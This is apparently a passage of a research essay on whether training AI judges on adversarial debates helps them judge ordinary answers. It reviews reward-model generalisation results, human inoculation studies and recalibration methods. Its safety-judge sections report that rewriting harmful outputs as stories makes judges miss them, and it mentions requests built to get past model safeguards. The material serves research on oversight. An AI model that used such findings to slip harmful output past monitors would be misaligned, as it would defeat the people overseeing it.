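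The Salesforce results support training on difficult examples more than they support training on misleading ones, because the newer models were trying to answer correctly and their mistakes occurred naturally. Debates might still help a judge with ordinary answers if hard examples generally prepare it for easier ones. However, in the randomised question-answering study, training only on questions that had fooled a model lowered scores on varied tests.

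### Updating an old judge

A developer with a working judge may prefer to update it rather than train a new one. Singh and colleagues took judges trained on older responses and trained them for one more pass on newer responses. They tried this only on mathematics and only with DPO. The table shows averages across the three base models.

| Training | Older models' responses | Newer models' responses |
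|---|---|---|
| Older responses only | 54.8% | 51.4% |
| Newer responses only | 54.4% | 56.6% |
| Older responses, then newer ones | 54.1% | 52.7% |

The paper describes the updated judges as the most balanced. This is true in the sense that, on average, their scores on older and newer responses are the closest together. But they were no more accurate on older responses than judges trained only on newer ones, and nearly 4 points less accurate on newer responses.

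Judges retrained from scratch were 3.7 to 4.3 points more accurate on newer responses than updated judges, and two of the three updated judges gained less than a point over the judges they started from. These scores don't support the researchers' conclusion that updating a judge provides most of the benefit of retraining it.

The balance probably came from how little the updated judges changed. They had one pass over the newer responses, while the retrained judges had three. The researchers also chose a DPO setting that normally keeps a model close to its starting point. Letting the updated judges change more, with a looser setting, did not help: they averaged 53.1 percent on older responses and 51.3 percent on newer ones.

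### Questions the judge has seen before

New questions lowered the judges' scores more than new answering models did. On mathematics, judges scored an average of 4.9 points lower on unfamiliar questions than on new responses to questions from their training. The largest drop was from 81.3 to 71.1 percent, for the 24-billion-parameter judge trained on newer responses with the combined method. On MMLU-Pro, the drops ranged from 1.2 to 4.5 points.

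The trained judges probably lost these points because they had memorised some of the answers to the familiar questions. A judge that has memorised the answer 42 can pick the right response without checking the reasoning. Harder questions don't explain the loss, because the untrained judges scored only 0.3 points lower on the unfamiliar mathematics questions.

Singh and colleagues take this as a failure to generalise to new questions. But the judges still did far better than untrained judges on unfamiliar questions, so familiar questions may instead have given them an unfair advantage. Either way, if a debate experiment's test reuses questions from training, or even the documents behind them, researchers can mistake memory for transfer. Anthropic's debate experiment carried this risk.

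### High scores for the wrong reason

A judge can also do well on unfamiliar questions without having learned what its developers intended. Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) built an early systematic test of this in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*. They trained reward models to pick which of two responses better follows an instruction, then tested them on a different kind of instruction. They tried 69 such shifts, mostly with LLaMA-30B, a 30-billion-parameter model.

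The reward models often did well when the shift was simply large. Training on Python programming gave 84 percent accuracy on questions about American history, and training on easy visual puzzles gave 75 percent on much harder ones. Guessing would score 50 percent.

Other shifts were designed to expose flaws in the models' judgements. After training on ordinary instructions, the reward models often preferred a response that blatantly disobeyed the instruction if the prompt offered $100 for disobeying. They also preferred answers that repeated common human misconceptions. Clymer and colleagues suspected that the models had learned to favour responses typical of internet text. The reward models chose the correct response 66 percent of the time on average, but 70 percent of the time they chose the same response as an untrained model that always picked the more predictable one.

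The typical answer is right for most questions, but not for the contract question. Many contracts let either side leave after giving notice, so "yes, on sixty days' notice" is the more typical answer. A judge that prefers typical answers would approve it, despite scoring well on programming and history questions.

To compare training methods, Clymer and colleagues picked the 15 most challenging shifts and calculated

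(S − Z)/T

where S is accuracy on the new material after training on the old, Z is the accuracy of always choosing the more predictable response, and T is the accuracy a model reaches when it trains on the new material directly. Matching direct training on all 15 shifts would have given an average of 48 percent. Standard fine-tuning managed 4 percent, although it produced reward models that were 94 percent accurate when they trained and tested on the same kind of material. The best method, which takes its verdict from patterns in the model's internal activity, reached 12 percent. Even so, it was close to chance or worse on six of the 15 shifts.

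These losses are far larger than those in the Salesforce study, but the researchers had picked shifts on which standard fine-tuning did badly, so the results show how badly transfer can fail rather than how it typically performs. Larger models performed better on shifts that were simply large, but on average no better on those designed to expose unwanted learned behavior.

GENIES is now a historical benchmark, built around a model from early 2023, and no single test has clearly replaced it. Later research has tended to study one kind of shift at a time. Researchers studying easy-to-hard generalization test whether training on easy tasks prepares a model for hard ones, while those studying weak-to-strong generalization measure how well a strong model can learn from a weaker one supervising it. The Salesforce study examines another kind of shift, a change in the answering model.

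GENIES also measures only average accuracy, so a judge could pass all its tests and still be unsafe to train against. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

### A change of style

Safety judges, which decide whether a model's output is harmful, provide evidence about transfer in the opposite direction, from ordinary cases to adversarial ones. Developers usually validate them on standard sets of outputs and then use them on outputs from models that someone is trying to manipulate. Even a harmless change to an output can affect these judges' decisions.

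In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite 100 outputs, half of them harmful, as bullet points, a news report or a story. The rewrites were meant to preserve the content, and their human labels matched the original labels at least 99 percent of the time. The table shows how four safety judges did on the original outputs and on the stories.

| Judge | Harmful outputs missed, original | Harmful outputs missed, story | Harmless outputs flagged, original | Harmless outputs flagged, story |
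|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |
| LLaMA Guard | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |

The HarmBench judge missed 18 of 50 harmful outputs when they read like stories, compared with 6 of 50 otherwise. It also flagged fewer harmless outputs, so part of the change was a higher threshold for calling something harmful. But its discrimination (d′) also fell, from about 1.9 to 1.4 under the equal-variance model. ShieldGemma's d′ barely changed, from about 1.3 to 1.2, so it had mostly become more lenient. These estimates are rough because each rate comes from only 50 outputs.

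The other styles did less harm. News reports raised the HarmBench judge's miss rate to 24 percent, while bullet points slightly improved every judge's accuracy. Since nobody chose these styles to mislead a judge, the results also show how much ordinary shift can reduce accuracy. If a debate-trained judge does badly on an assistant's chatty paragraphs, the style may explain it as much as the lack of an opponent does.

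### An audit with 6,642 human labels

In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), researchers at the Technical University of Munich and the Montreal research institute Mila report a larger audit of safety judges. They asked four language models for harmful content, sometimes directly and sometimes in ways meant to get past the models' safeguards. People labelled 6,642 of the outputs, and the researchers compared these labels with the verdicts of four safety judges. On sets with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs, the judges did only slightly better than guessing.

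No threshold could have made one judge, JailJudge, reliable on outputs from Llama 3.1 8B. It gave a random harmful output a higher score than a random harmless one between 48 and 64 percent of the time, depending on how the researchers had made the request. Guessing would do so 50 percent of the time.

However, these figures probably understate how well the judges would do in normal use. To save labelling time, people reviewed only outputs that another automated judge had flagged as harmful, and they agreed with that judge on 22 percent of them. The harmless outputs in the audit were therefore all ones that this judge had got wrong, and the audit included few clear refusals, which are easy to recognise.

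Some of the hardest outputs to judge came from direct requests, with no attempt to get past the safeguards, so such attempts can't explain all of the errors either. The HarmBench judge was right 45 percent of the time on Llama 3.1 8B's responses to direct requests, compared with 58 percent on responses from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. Accuracy also depended on the subject of the request. When the researchers kept only the 41 requests whose outputs the judges classified most accurately, average accuracy rose to 70 percent.

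A panel of judges wouldn't solve this, because on some subjects almost all the judges agreed and were still wrong. When three misjudged an output, the fourth usually did too.

### Why failure in one direction does not predict success in the other

If judges that do well on ordinary outputs fail on adversarial ones, then judging adversarial outputs requires something that ordinary practice didn't teach. This doesn't show that training on adversarial examples would produce better judges overall, because ordinary outputs may require skills that adversarial practice doesn't teach.

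Suppose that judging an assistant's contract advice requires finding exceptions in distant clauses and calculating dates correctly, while judging debates requires finding exceptions and noticing when a quotation has been cut short. Training on either material will teach a judge to find exceptions. But a judge trained on ordinary advice will fail on debates that depend on shortened quotations, and one trained on debates will spot those quotations but approve a paragraph that counts sixty days from the wrong date.

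If judging ordinary advice took only the skill of finding exceptions, a judge trained on ordinary advice would still fail on debates, but a debate-trained judge would do well on ordinary advice. The first judge would also fail on debates if ordinary advice took other skills, so a developer can't tell from that failure which case applies. The developer can only find out by testing a debate-trained judge on ordinary advice.

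The safety audits did not train judges on adversarial outputs and then test them on ordinary ones. They used judges that were already trained, on different data. The Salesforce study tested a mild shift, between older and newer responses, in both directions and included an untrained judge for comparison. A judge trained on older responses missed about a sixth of its possible improvement on newer mathematics responses, while one trained on newer responses missed only about a seventeenth on older ones. Even for this mild shift, the result in one direction would have been a poor guide to the result in the other.

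## Do people trained to resist manipulation become more discerning or only more suspicious?

The judge in the original debate proposal is a person, and psychologists have studied whether practice at resisting manipulation improves people's judgment. Most of this research concerns inoculation, in which people see a weakened form of a misleading technique so that they will resist the full-strength version later. After this training, they rate true and false news items.

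The tests include true items that nobody wrote to mislead, so they can show whether trained people start rejecting good information. They show less about how trained people handle honest mistakes like the assistant's, because the false items are deliberately manipulative.

### Fifteen minutes as a fake news creator

In *Bad News*, a free browser game, the player tries to gain followers by spreading misinformation without losing all credibility. The game teaches six techniques, including impersonation, emotional language, conspiracy theories and discrediting opponents. It takes about 15 minutes, and people have played it more than a million times. *Go Viral!* is a five-minute version about COVID-19 that teaches three techniques.

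In a 2019 study, Roozenbeek and van der Linden put a voluntary survey inside the game *Bad News*. About 14,000 players rated the reliability of five items from 1 to 7, before and after playing. The researchers had written the three false items and taken the two true ones from real news. Ratings of each false item fell by at least 0.30 standard deviations, while ratings of the true items barely changed.

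Those players had chosen to take part, and there was no control group. In *Good News about Bad News*, Basol, Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2020) randomly assigned 198 people to the game or a control group and found a larger effect, 0.60 standard deviations. The test headlines were different from those in the game, so what the players learned carried over to new examples.

The researchers chose the false posts more for the technique they use than for being false. Roozenbeek, Traberg and van der Linden (2022) acknowledge in *Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation* that some posts in such tests may contain some truth. A player can therefore do well by noticing loaded language, without checking any facts. That would not help with the assistant's calm, accurately quoted paragraph about clause 12.

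### Lower ratings for true news too

If people rate false items lower after training, they could be better at telling true from false, or they could be more suspicious of all items, including true ones. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, reanalysed the raw data from five papers on inoculation games to separate these two effects. Some of the original researchers had collected ratings of true items but left them out of their main analysis or didn't report them at all.

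The reanalysis treats each point on the seven-point scale as a possible threshold. It measures discrimination by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a person rates a random true item above a random false one, with ties counting as half. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination.

The measure of suspicion uses H, the share of true items a person accepts at a given threshold, and F, the share of false items accepted:

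B″ = [(1 − H)(1 − F) − HF] / [(1 − H)(1 − F) + HF]

B″ runs from −1 for extreme trust to 1 for extreme suspicion. A person who accepts 80 percent of true items and 20 percent of false ones scores 0, while one who accepts 60 percent of true items and 10 percent of false ones scores 0.71. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham averaged B″ over the thresholds.

The table shows the four reanalysed trials that compared players with a control group. The second figure in each cell is the average across all the tests after the game.

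| Trial | Discrimination, players | Discrimination, control | Suspicion, players | Suspicion, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Bad News*, 2020 (198 people) | 0.73 → 0.75 | 0.70 → 0.71 | 0.07 → 0.24 | 0.03 → 0.07 |
| *Bad News*, 2021, first trial (118) | 0.88 → 0.88 | 0.87 → 0.86 | −0.16 → 0.14 | −0.21 → −0.14 |
| *Bad News*, 2021, second trial (110) | 0.74 → 0.77 | 0.71 → 0.71 | 0.05 → 0.20 | −0.01 → 0.03 |
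| *Go Viral!*, 2021 (386) | 0.86 → 0.89 | 0.84 → 0.86 | 0.05 → 0.21 | 0.08 → 0.11 |

Suspicion rose clearly among players in every trial. Discrimination improved significantly only in the *Go Viral!* trial, and only a week after the game, when participants rated a new set of items. People who had played Tetris instead also improved on that set, so the new items were probably easier.

Discrimination also rose in the large 2019 study, from 0.88 to 0.91. But the true items had received so much media coverage that many players already rated them near the top of the scale. A player who became more suspicious of everything might still have given top ratings to news they knew was true and lower ratings to the invented items, which would look like better discrimination.

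Modirrousta-Galian and Higham argue that general suspicion can do more harm than misinformation. Doubting sound evidence about COVID-19 vaccines may lead people to refuse them, which they consider worse than believing that 5G towers cause the disease. They also cite a 2020 study by Clayton and colleagues in which a general warning about misleading information lowered belief in both true and false headlines. Most news that people see is true, so rejecting even slightly more of the true stories can do more harm than catching more false ones does good. The same can happen with a judge when most of the answers it evaluates are correct.

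### A larger analysis with the opposite conclusion

*A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2026) is the strongest reply. It also used signal detection theory, but on 33 experiments with 37,025 participants, and found that both games and videos consistently improved discrimination. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, says it also found no added bias towards rejecting news, and calls the result a direct rebuttal of the 2023 reanalysis.

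The two analyses may not disagree much about discrimination. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham tested each experiment separately, and some experiments had fewer than 60 players, too few to detect a small gain. Discrimination rose in seven of the eight groups of players they examined and stayed level in the other. Among the control groups, it rose in two, fell in two and stayed level in one. A meta-analysis can detect a small but consistent effect like this.

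The disagreement about suspicion is harder to resolve. Videos may arouse less suspicion than games, and Simchon and colleagues included both. A 2023 meta-analysis by Lu, Hu and colleagues, who clarified its methods in a 2025 *Correction*, also found better discrimination across a mixture of games and other training. But *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) reports that, in the experiments included in both the meta-analysis and the 2023 reanalysis, the training appears to have mostly lowered belief in true news.

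Researchers on both sides have a stake in the answer. Van der Linden co-wrote the first *Bad News* study and the new meta-analysis, and two of the three researchers who wrote *Re-examining the bad news game* also wrote the critical reanalysis.

Seabrooke and colleagues also retested the most impressive result for *Bad News*. In 2023, Iyengar and colleagues had reported a gain among 1,002 people in India, and the reanalysis put the improvement in discrimination at 0.45 standard deviations. But everyone had rated one set of headlines before the game and a different set after it, so the second set might have been easier. Seabrooke and colleagues gave the same headlines to 150 Indian participants and reversed the order of the sets for about half of them.

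Neither discrimination (0.73 before the game, 0.72 after) nor suspicion changed significantly. Even participants who saw the headlines in the original order showed no gain in discrimination, so headline order alone doesn't explain the earlier result. The new study was large enough to detect a gain of 0.30 standard deviations but could easily have missed a much smaller one. Each test also had only two true headlines, too few to measure belief in true news well.

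### Adding correct verdicts

A *Bad News* player practises writing misinformation and gets little practice in recognising true news. A debate judge in training, unlike the player, would judge cases and then learn the right verdicts.

Leder and colleagues tested a version closer to judge training in 2024 by adding feedback exercises after the game. Seabrooke and colleagues list the results of their experiment with 2,558 participants, in standard deviations:

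| Training | Change in discrimination | Change in suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| Game only | −0.05 (not significant) | +0.35 |
| Game and feedback exercises | +0.06 | +0.16 |

Feedback roughly halved the rise in suspicion, but the gain in discrimination was tiny. A later experiment by the same group, with 882 participants, found a larger gain of 0.19 and slightly less suspicion than before. It had no control group, so the cause of the change is unclear. Seabrooke and colleagues consider feedback promising but say the gains so far are negligible.

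They also suggest that the game may teach the wrong cues. Reputable newspapers publish polarised coverage too, so polarising language may be a poor sign of falsehood. Emphatic language is an equally poor sign of falsehood in a debate where both sides use it.

Another possibility is that explicit rules interfere with what people already do well. In a 2024 study by Modirrousta-Galian and colleagues, participants said they judged most headlines by guesswork or intuition, yet they still told true from false better than chance. Seabrooke and colleagues therefore favour inductive training, in which people see many examples and learn the answer to each, much as a model judge learns from labelled debates. An early attempt with news headlines did not make people better at telling true from false, but the method worked much better for telling photographs of real faces from AI-generated ones.

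### From the test page to the news feed

Participants in these studies know that they are rating reliability, which prompts them to look for manipulation. In everyday use, nobody gives the office manager that prompt. In *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) note substantial evidence that trained people recognise a technique when asked about it directly, but doubt that people also notice it unprompted and disengage from the post. They tested training against emotional manipulation in a feed, which is closer to testing transfer to ordinary questions than the standard test is. The training had only limited effectiveness there, a less encouraging result than on the standard test.

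The effects also fade. In the second *Bad News* trial of 2021, the rise in suspicion was no longer detectable after nine weeks. In the first trial it lasted 13 weeks, but those participants took several tests in between, which may have acted as reminders. By the end, even the Tetris players had become more suspicious. *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation through an Online Game Based on the Inoculation Theory* (2023) reports that a five-day game improved recognition of misinformation, but the improvement had disappeared by the follow-up.

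A model judge keeps its trained weights and can learn from thousands of cases, so the fading of people's gains after a 15-minute game is little evidence of how long a model's training would last. The rise in suspicion is more relevant, because it shows that practice focused on deception can make a judge more ready to suspect deception before it makes the judge better at detecting it. For a human judge, the fading also matters, since one training course might not be enough.

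### The same debates before people and AI models

Inoculation studies train people on headlines rather than arguments. Carro and colleagues showed people and AI models actual debates but trained neither. Each of their 507 human participants took part in only one debate or consultancy, so nobody could improve with practice. In 2023, Michael and colleagues showed that debate helps human judges more than consultancy does when the debaters can read a text hidden from the judge. In Carro and colleagues' study, however, the debaters' only advantage was greater knowledge and skill.

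The debates covered ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror molecules and exascale computers. Each participant first chose between two general statements, for instance that supersonic passenger aircraft had existed or that they never had. The participant then chose between two more specific statements on the topic, read a debate about them between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. About half the participants in each condition held the wrong general belief. Since every participant had to pick one of two statements, becoming more suspicious of both couldn't raise their scores.

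The number of judges who changed their minds in each direction can be calculated from the published percentages. The last column covers AI judges that the researchers had told to hold a false general belief.

| Judge | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected under a false instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 17 of 162 (10%) | 13 of 172 (8%) |
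| GPT-5.2 | 13 of 30 (43%) | 2 of 168 (1%) | 6 of 165 (4%) |
| GPT-4o | 8 of 27 (30%) | 11 of 171 (6%) | 42 of 163 (26%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 14 (43%) | 0 of 184 (0%) | 12 of 186 (6%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 of 16 (63%) | 11 of 180 (6%) | 40 of 191 (21%) |

Without the false instruction, three of the five models corrected a larger share of their wrong answers than people did. People gained more overall largely because more than half of them started out wrong, while the models started out right on most questions. The contrast in the title, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, is therefore due in large part to how much room each judge had to improve. However, the models gave few wrong answers, and each was given most debates twice, with the arguments in a different order.

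Under the false instruction, every model corrected a smaller share of its wrong answers, although GPT-4o's share fell only from 30 to 26 percent. But a model told to believe that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed is following an instruction, unlike a person who mistakenly believes it. The prompt also told the model to change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have found these instructions contradictory, so the wrong answers it kept may not show how it would treat a belief of its own.

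Smaller models favored the argument that came first, and better arguments may not fix this. Without any false instruction, Llama 3.1 8B was right 83.3 percent of the time when the argument for the correct statement came first, but only 42.4 percent when it came second. Training on debates in both orders might greatly improve accuracy on debates by removing this bias, but none of that gain would carry over to judging a single paragraph with no second argument.

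The consultancy condition is closer to the office manager's position, because people heard from only one AI system. They corrected 16 of 39 wrong answers but abandoned 18 of 41 right ones. Even so, their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, compared with 58 to 68 after a debate. Trusting a single persuasive adviser too much was a bigger problem for these untrained people than being too suspicious.

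## How can a judge's transfer be tested and improved?

The scam-video study compared a debate-trained judge with an ordinary copy, but the two did not get equal training. OpenAI's verifier study produced both adversarially trained and ordinary verifiers but never tested them on the same ordinary solutions. A single experiment could use existing methods to train both kinds of judge equally and test them on the same ordinary solutions.

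### Three copies of one judge

The experimenter makes three copies of one model. The first trains on debates, the second on single answers from an assistant trying to answer correctly, and the third on an even mix of the two. All three train on the same questions, say about cleaning and catering contracts, and are shown the correct verdict after each example. Half of the assistant's answers should be wrong, as in the debates, because otherwise the copies would learn different thresholds from the difference in error rates rather than from the debating.

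The experimenter can keep the copies' computation nearly equal by including the contract in every example. If the contract has 20,000 words, replacing a 100-word paragraph with a 600-word debate adds only 2.5 percent to what the judge reads, so the copies can have the same number of verdicts and use almost the same computation. The method also uses computation to run the debaters, which the experimenter should report separately.

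Each copy then judges new debates and new single answers, on contracts like those in training and on unfamiliar subjects such as medicine. The results in the table are invented. They show the percentage of correct verdicts when half the answers are wrong and each copy uses its best threshold.

| Training | Debates, familiar subjects | Debates, new subjects | Ordinary answers, familiar subjects | Ordinary answers, new subjects |
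|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65 | 64 | 73 | 72 |
| Debates | 80 | 75 | 84 | 82 |
| Ordinary answers | 69 | 67 | 83 | 80 |
| Half of each | 78 | 74 | 85 | 82 |

The debate-trained copy's leads of 1 and 2 points over the ordinary copy in the last two columns would support the claim about ordinary questions, if they are too large to be chance. If the debate-trained copy scored 80 or less in the last column, the claim would fail for new subjects, however well that copy judged debates. Its 10-point lead over the untrained copy is weak evidence for the claim, because ordinary training produced most of the same gain.

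A lead only on familiar subjects would resemble the result of the 20-round study of adversarial writing. It could still be useful to a company that keeps asking about the same contracts. If the mixed copy beat the ordinary copy but the debate-trained copy did not, developers should add debates to their ordinary data rather than replace it.

These columns report how judges perform on finished answers. A developer who wants to use the judge's scores as a reward should also train a policy against each copy and have people check the results, since reward models with almost equal benchmark scores have produced policies of different quality.

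### The frozen-judge test

*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* proposes a different test. Radhakrishnan would first train a debater and a judge together on tasks with known answers. He would then freeze the judge and train a debater on a new task whose answers are also known, probably without sharing weights with the earlier debater. If the judge has learned how to evaluate arguments in general, it should give reliably good answers on the new task once the debaters argue well enough.

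This would be a demanding test of debate, because the subject is new and the debaters keep improving against a judge that can't adapt. But the judge hears two debaters on every question, so one that rejects claims only after an objection could pass and still approve the assistant's paragraph about clause 12. Rising accuracy might also be due to the debaters, as it was in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*.

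The experimenter could also test ordinary use by showing the frozen judge single answers to the new task's questions and showing the same answers to a frozen judge trained on ordinary answers. Doing this once would be enough, because neither judge is still being trained.

### Ruling out other explanations

Like Anthropic's experiment, this one needs a judge that sees the questions and answers but not the arguments or the contract. If that judge improves on new questions, something in the questions reveals the answers, perhaps because "no" is usually right.

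The debates and the single answers should also use the same questions. Elasky and colleagues scored the same questions in several formats, so differences between formats couldn't be due to harder questions. On logic puzzles, their judges' error rate was 5 to 7 percentage points lower when the stronger model argued for its answer than when they saw only the initial answer. The explanation helped judges recognise correct solutions, but it also made them more likely to approve wrong ones. A test of ordinary use should therefore include answers with and without an explanation.

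The mistakes in those answers should be natural, and people who know the subject should check every label without seeing the judge's verdict or any debate. This checking is probably the largest expense. If 5 percent of an assistant's answers are wrong, finding 1,000 mistakes means checking about 20,000 answers. An automated judge could pick out likely mistakes and save most of that work, but the sample would leave out the mistakes that judge misses.

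Some of the test debates in the debate columns should use debaters from a model family not used for debaters in training. This would show whether the judge has only learned the habits of the training debaters.

### What to measure

A single accuracy figure would hide most of what a developer needs to know. The experimenter should report discrimination, as d′ or the area under the curve, and the share of right answers that each judge rejects. With H and F again standing for the shares of right and wrong answers accepted, and w for the share of answers that are wrong in everyday use, accuracy in everyday use is

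(1 − w)H + w(1 − F)

The experimenter can therefore test on equal numbers of right and wrong answers and calculate accuracy for any base rate afterwards, as long as the sample represents each kind fairly. A balanced sample also gives a much better estimate of F. Suppose a judge accepts 45 percent of wrong answers. If a random sample of 2,000 ordinary answers includes 100 wrong ones, the estimate of that rate has a standard error of 5 percentage points. A balanced sample of the same size includes 1,000 wrong answers, which reduces the standard error to 1.6 points.

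Calibration should be measured separately from how well a judge ranks answers. The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², where p is the judge's probability that an answer is right and y is 1 if it is right and 0 if it isn't. Lower scores are better. A 90 percent probability scores 0.01 if the answer is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) points out that a judge can keep ranking answers equally well while its probabilities become unusable. Conversely, if 95 percent of answers are right, a judge that gives every answer a 95 percent chance is perfectly calibrated but can't tell right answers from wrong ones.

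### How many questions the test needs

Suppose the ordinary copy gets 80 percent of verdicts right and the experimenter wants to detect a rise to 82 percent. The usual standard is a 5 percent chance of a false alarm when there is no difference (significance), and an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference when it exists (power). If each judge gets its own set of questions, each set needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

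The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 are the bell-curve values for the chosen significance level and power. With p₁ = 0.80 and p₂ = 0.82, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.3076 / 0.0004, or about 6,000 questions per judge.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends giving both models the same questions, because they tend to miss the same ones. The number of questions needed then depends on q, the share that exactly one judge gets right, and the term in square brackets becomes q − (p₂ − p₁)². When q is 10 percent, the test needs 7.84 × 0.0996 / 0.0004, or about 2,000 shared questions.

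Of those 2,000 questions, one would expect only the debate-trained judge to be right on 120 and only the ordinary judge to be right on 80. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) calls McNemar's test the standard test for this situation. The test uses only the 200 questions that exactly one judge gets right. Its statistic is (120 − 80)²/(120 + 80) = 8, well above the 3.84 needed for significance.

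If q were 20 percent instead, the test would need about 3,900 questions, so it is worth running a small trial first to measure how often the judges differ. The scam-video study found a difference of seven errors in 1,324 videos. By the same formula, detecting a gap that small would take about 14,000 videos if exactly one of the two judges was right on 5 percent of them. Card and colleagues also warn that when a test is too small, the differences that do reach significance tend to be exaggerated.

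These numbers can rise when several questions are about the same contract. Their results are related, so 2,000 such questions provide less information than 2,000 unrelated ones. With ten questions per contract and a correlation of 0.1 between results for the same contract, the experimenter would need almost twice as many questions.

More test questions won't reduce the effect of luck in training, though. Suppose a judge's accuracy varies by 1 point (one standard deviation) between otherwise identical training runs. The difference between two single runs then varies by 1.4 points, enough to hide a 2-point gain or produce a false one. Training each copy five times and comparing the averages reduces that to about 0.6 points, but takes five times as much training.

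The table also allows many comparisons, and some may look significant by chance. The experimenter should choose the main comparison in advance, preferably the one between the debate-trained and ordinary copies on ordinary answers about new subjects. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, corrects for every comparison between the models, including any a researcher might want to leave out.

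### Changing what the judge trains on

The simplest remedy for poor transfer is to mix ordinary answers into the training data. In the question-answering studies, this limited the harm from adversarial data, though sometimes only slightly. Wang and colleagues gave their scam judge some examples without debates but didn't test how much they helped. Adding ordinary answers requires checked labels for them and, on a fixed budget, leaves room for fewer debates. The developer also has to choose how many of the ordinary answers should be wrong. If wrong answers appear at their natural rate, the judge learns a suitable threshold but has few mistakes to learn from. If half are wrong, the judge sees plenty of mistakes, but the developer must correct its threshold afterwards.

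Another remedy is to vary the opponents. This helped somewhat in the 20-round study and in the reward-model experiments, but it brought no clear gain on ordinary material from new sources. The evidence that varied opponents make a judge robust is therefore stronger than the evidence that they help with everyday questions. Each extra opponent also requires more computation, and Wang and colleagues had to train three debaters for one judge.

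A developer can also keep training the judge on answers from real use. In the Salesforce study, one more pass over newer responses improved the judges much less than retraining them from scratch did. Continued training needs a steady supply of checked labels, and user complaints won't provide a fair sample. The office manager may discover a wrong answer that the judge approved, but will never see the right answers it blocked, so someone also has to check a random selection of rejected answers. The developer should probably also keep some debates in the training data so that the judge stays resistant to misleading arguments.

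### Resetting the threshold

Resetting the threshold requires no retraining, but the log-odds correction for a new base rate works reliably only if nothing else has changed. Afrin and Shihab tested this limitation on judges that gave a probability that an answer was right. When they artificially changed only the base rate, the correction improved the average Brier score from 0.233 to 0.214 if the new base rate was estimated from unlabelled answers, and to 0.173 if the true base rate was used. They then moved eight small judges between eight real tasks, including mathematics, programming and summarisation. In 49 percent of 448 cases, recalibrating on the old task and then correcting for the new task's base rate made the probabilities worse than the judge's original ones.

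Estimating the base rate from the judge's verdicts has a similar weakness. Simulations in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) showed that an estimate adjusted for the judge's error rates stays unbiased when the share of right answers changes but the judge's behaviour doesn't. But *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that the judge's behaviour can differ between answering models, and that even moderate differences can seriously distort the estimates. Error rates measured on debates are therefore a poor basis for setting the threshold for an assistant's answers, and the developer should measure the rates again on labelled answers from the assistant.

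### Recalibrating with a few new labels

Recalibration adjusts the judge's probabilities to match how often it is right. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a constant, which makes an overconfident judge's probabilities less extreme. Platt scaling multiplies the log-odds by one constant and adds another. In both cases, the developer chooses the constants using labelled answers.

Afrin and Shihab highlight that temperature scaling with only 16 labelled answers from the new task worsened the Brier score in 9 percent of cases, while Platt scaling fitted on another task worsened it in 34 percent. That comparison changes both the method and the source of the labels. Switching from the other task's labels to the new task's made little difference to temperature scaling, where the share of worsened cases fell from 13 to 9 percent, but a large difference to Platt scaling, where it fell from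 34 to 12 percent. These figures are rough because each case had only 24 test questions.

Sixteen labels take very little work to collect, but temperature scaling can't correct a judge that is too strict, since any probability below 50 percent stays below 50 percent. A debate-trained judge would need the added constant in Platt scaling. Better probabilities also don't guarantee better decisions. When Afrin and Shihab fitted Platt scaling on other tasks and kept a threshold of 50 percent, the share of answers accepted fell from 74 to 37 percent. The average penalty for the decisions rose from 0.51 to 0.73, while the penalty for abstaining was 0.5.

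Afrin and Shihab prove that no method can guarantee a judge's calibration on new answers without either labels for some of them or assumptions about them. Their proof uses a case like the following. Suppose two companies have assistants whose answers look identical to the judge, but one assistant is right 25 percent of the time and the other 75 percent. Whatever probability the judge gives, it will be off by at least 25 percentage points for one of the companies.

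### Recalibrating when the material changes

A method presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2026 avoids new labels by making an assumption about what stays the same. It is called Robust Weighted Conformal Inference (RoWCI) and comes from *Reliable LLM-as-a-judge Evaluation via Transferable Calibration*. It puts an interval around an estimated score, intended to contain the true score a chosen share of the time, say 90 percent. Lee, Noh and colleagues (2026), in *Range-GRPO*, describe how they adapted it:

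1. The judge reduces each answer to a few features relevant to judging it.
2. A scoring model learns from labelled answers to predict the true score from those features.
3. On a second labelled set, the developer records how far each prediction was from the true score.
4. A classifier learns to tell the features of old answers from those of new, unlabelled ones. Each recorded error gets the weight (m_old/m_new) × p/(1 − p), where p is the classifier's probability that the features came from a new answer, and m_old and m_new are the numbers of answers it trained on.
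5. The interval extends on both sides of the prediction far enough to cover 90 percent of the weighted errors, with an allowance for the new answer itself.

If the classifier was trained on equal numbers of old and new answers and gives p = 0.8 for a recorded error, that error counts four times.

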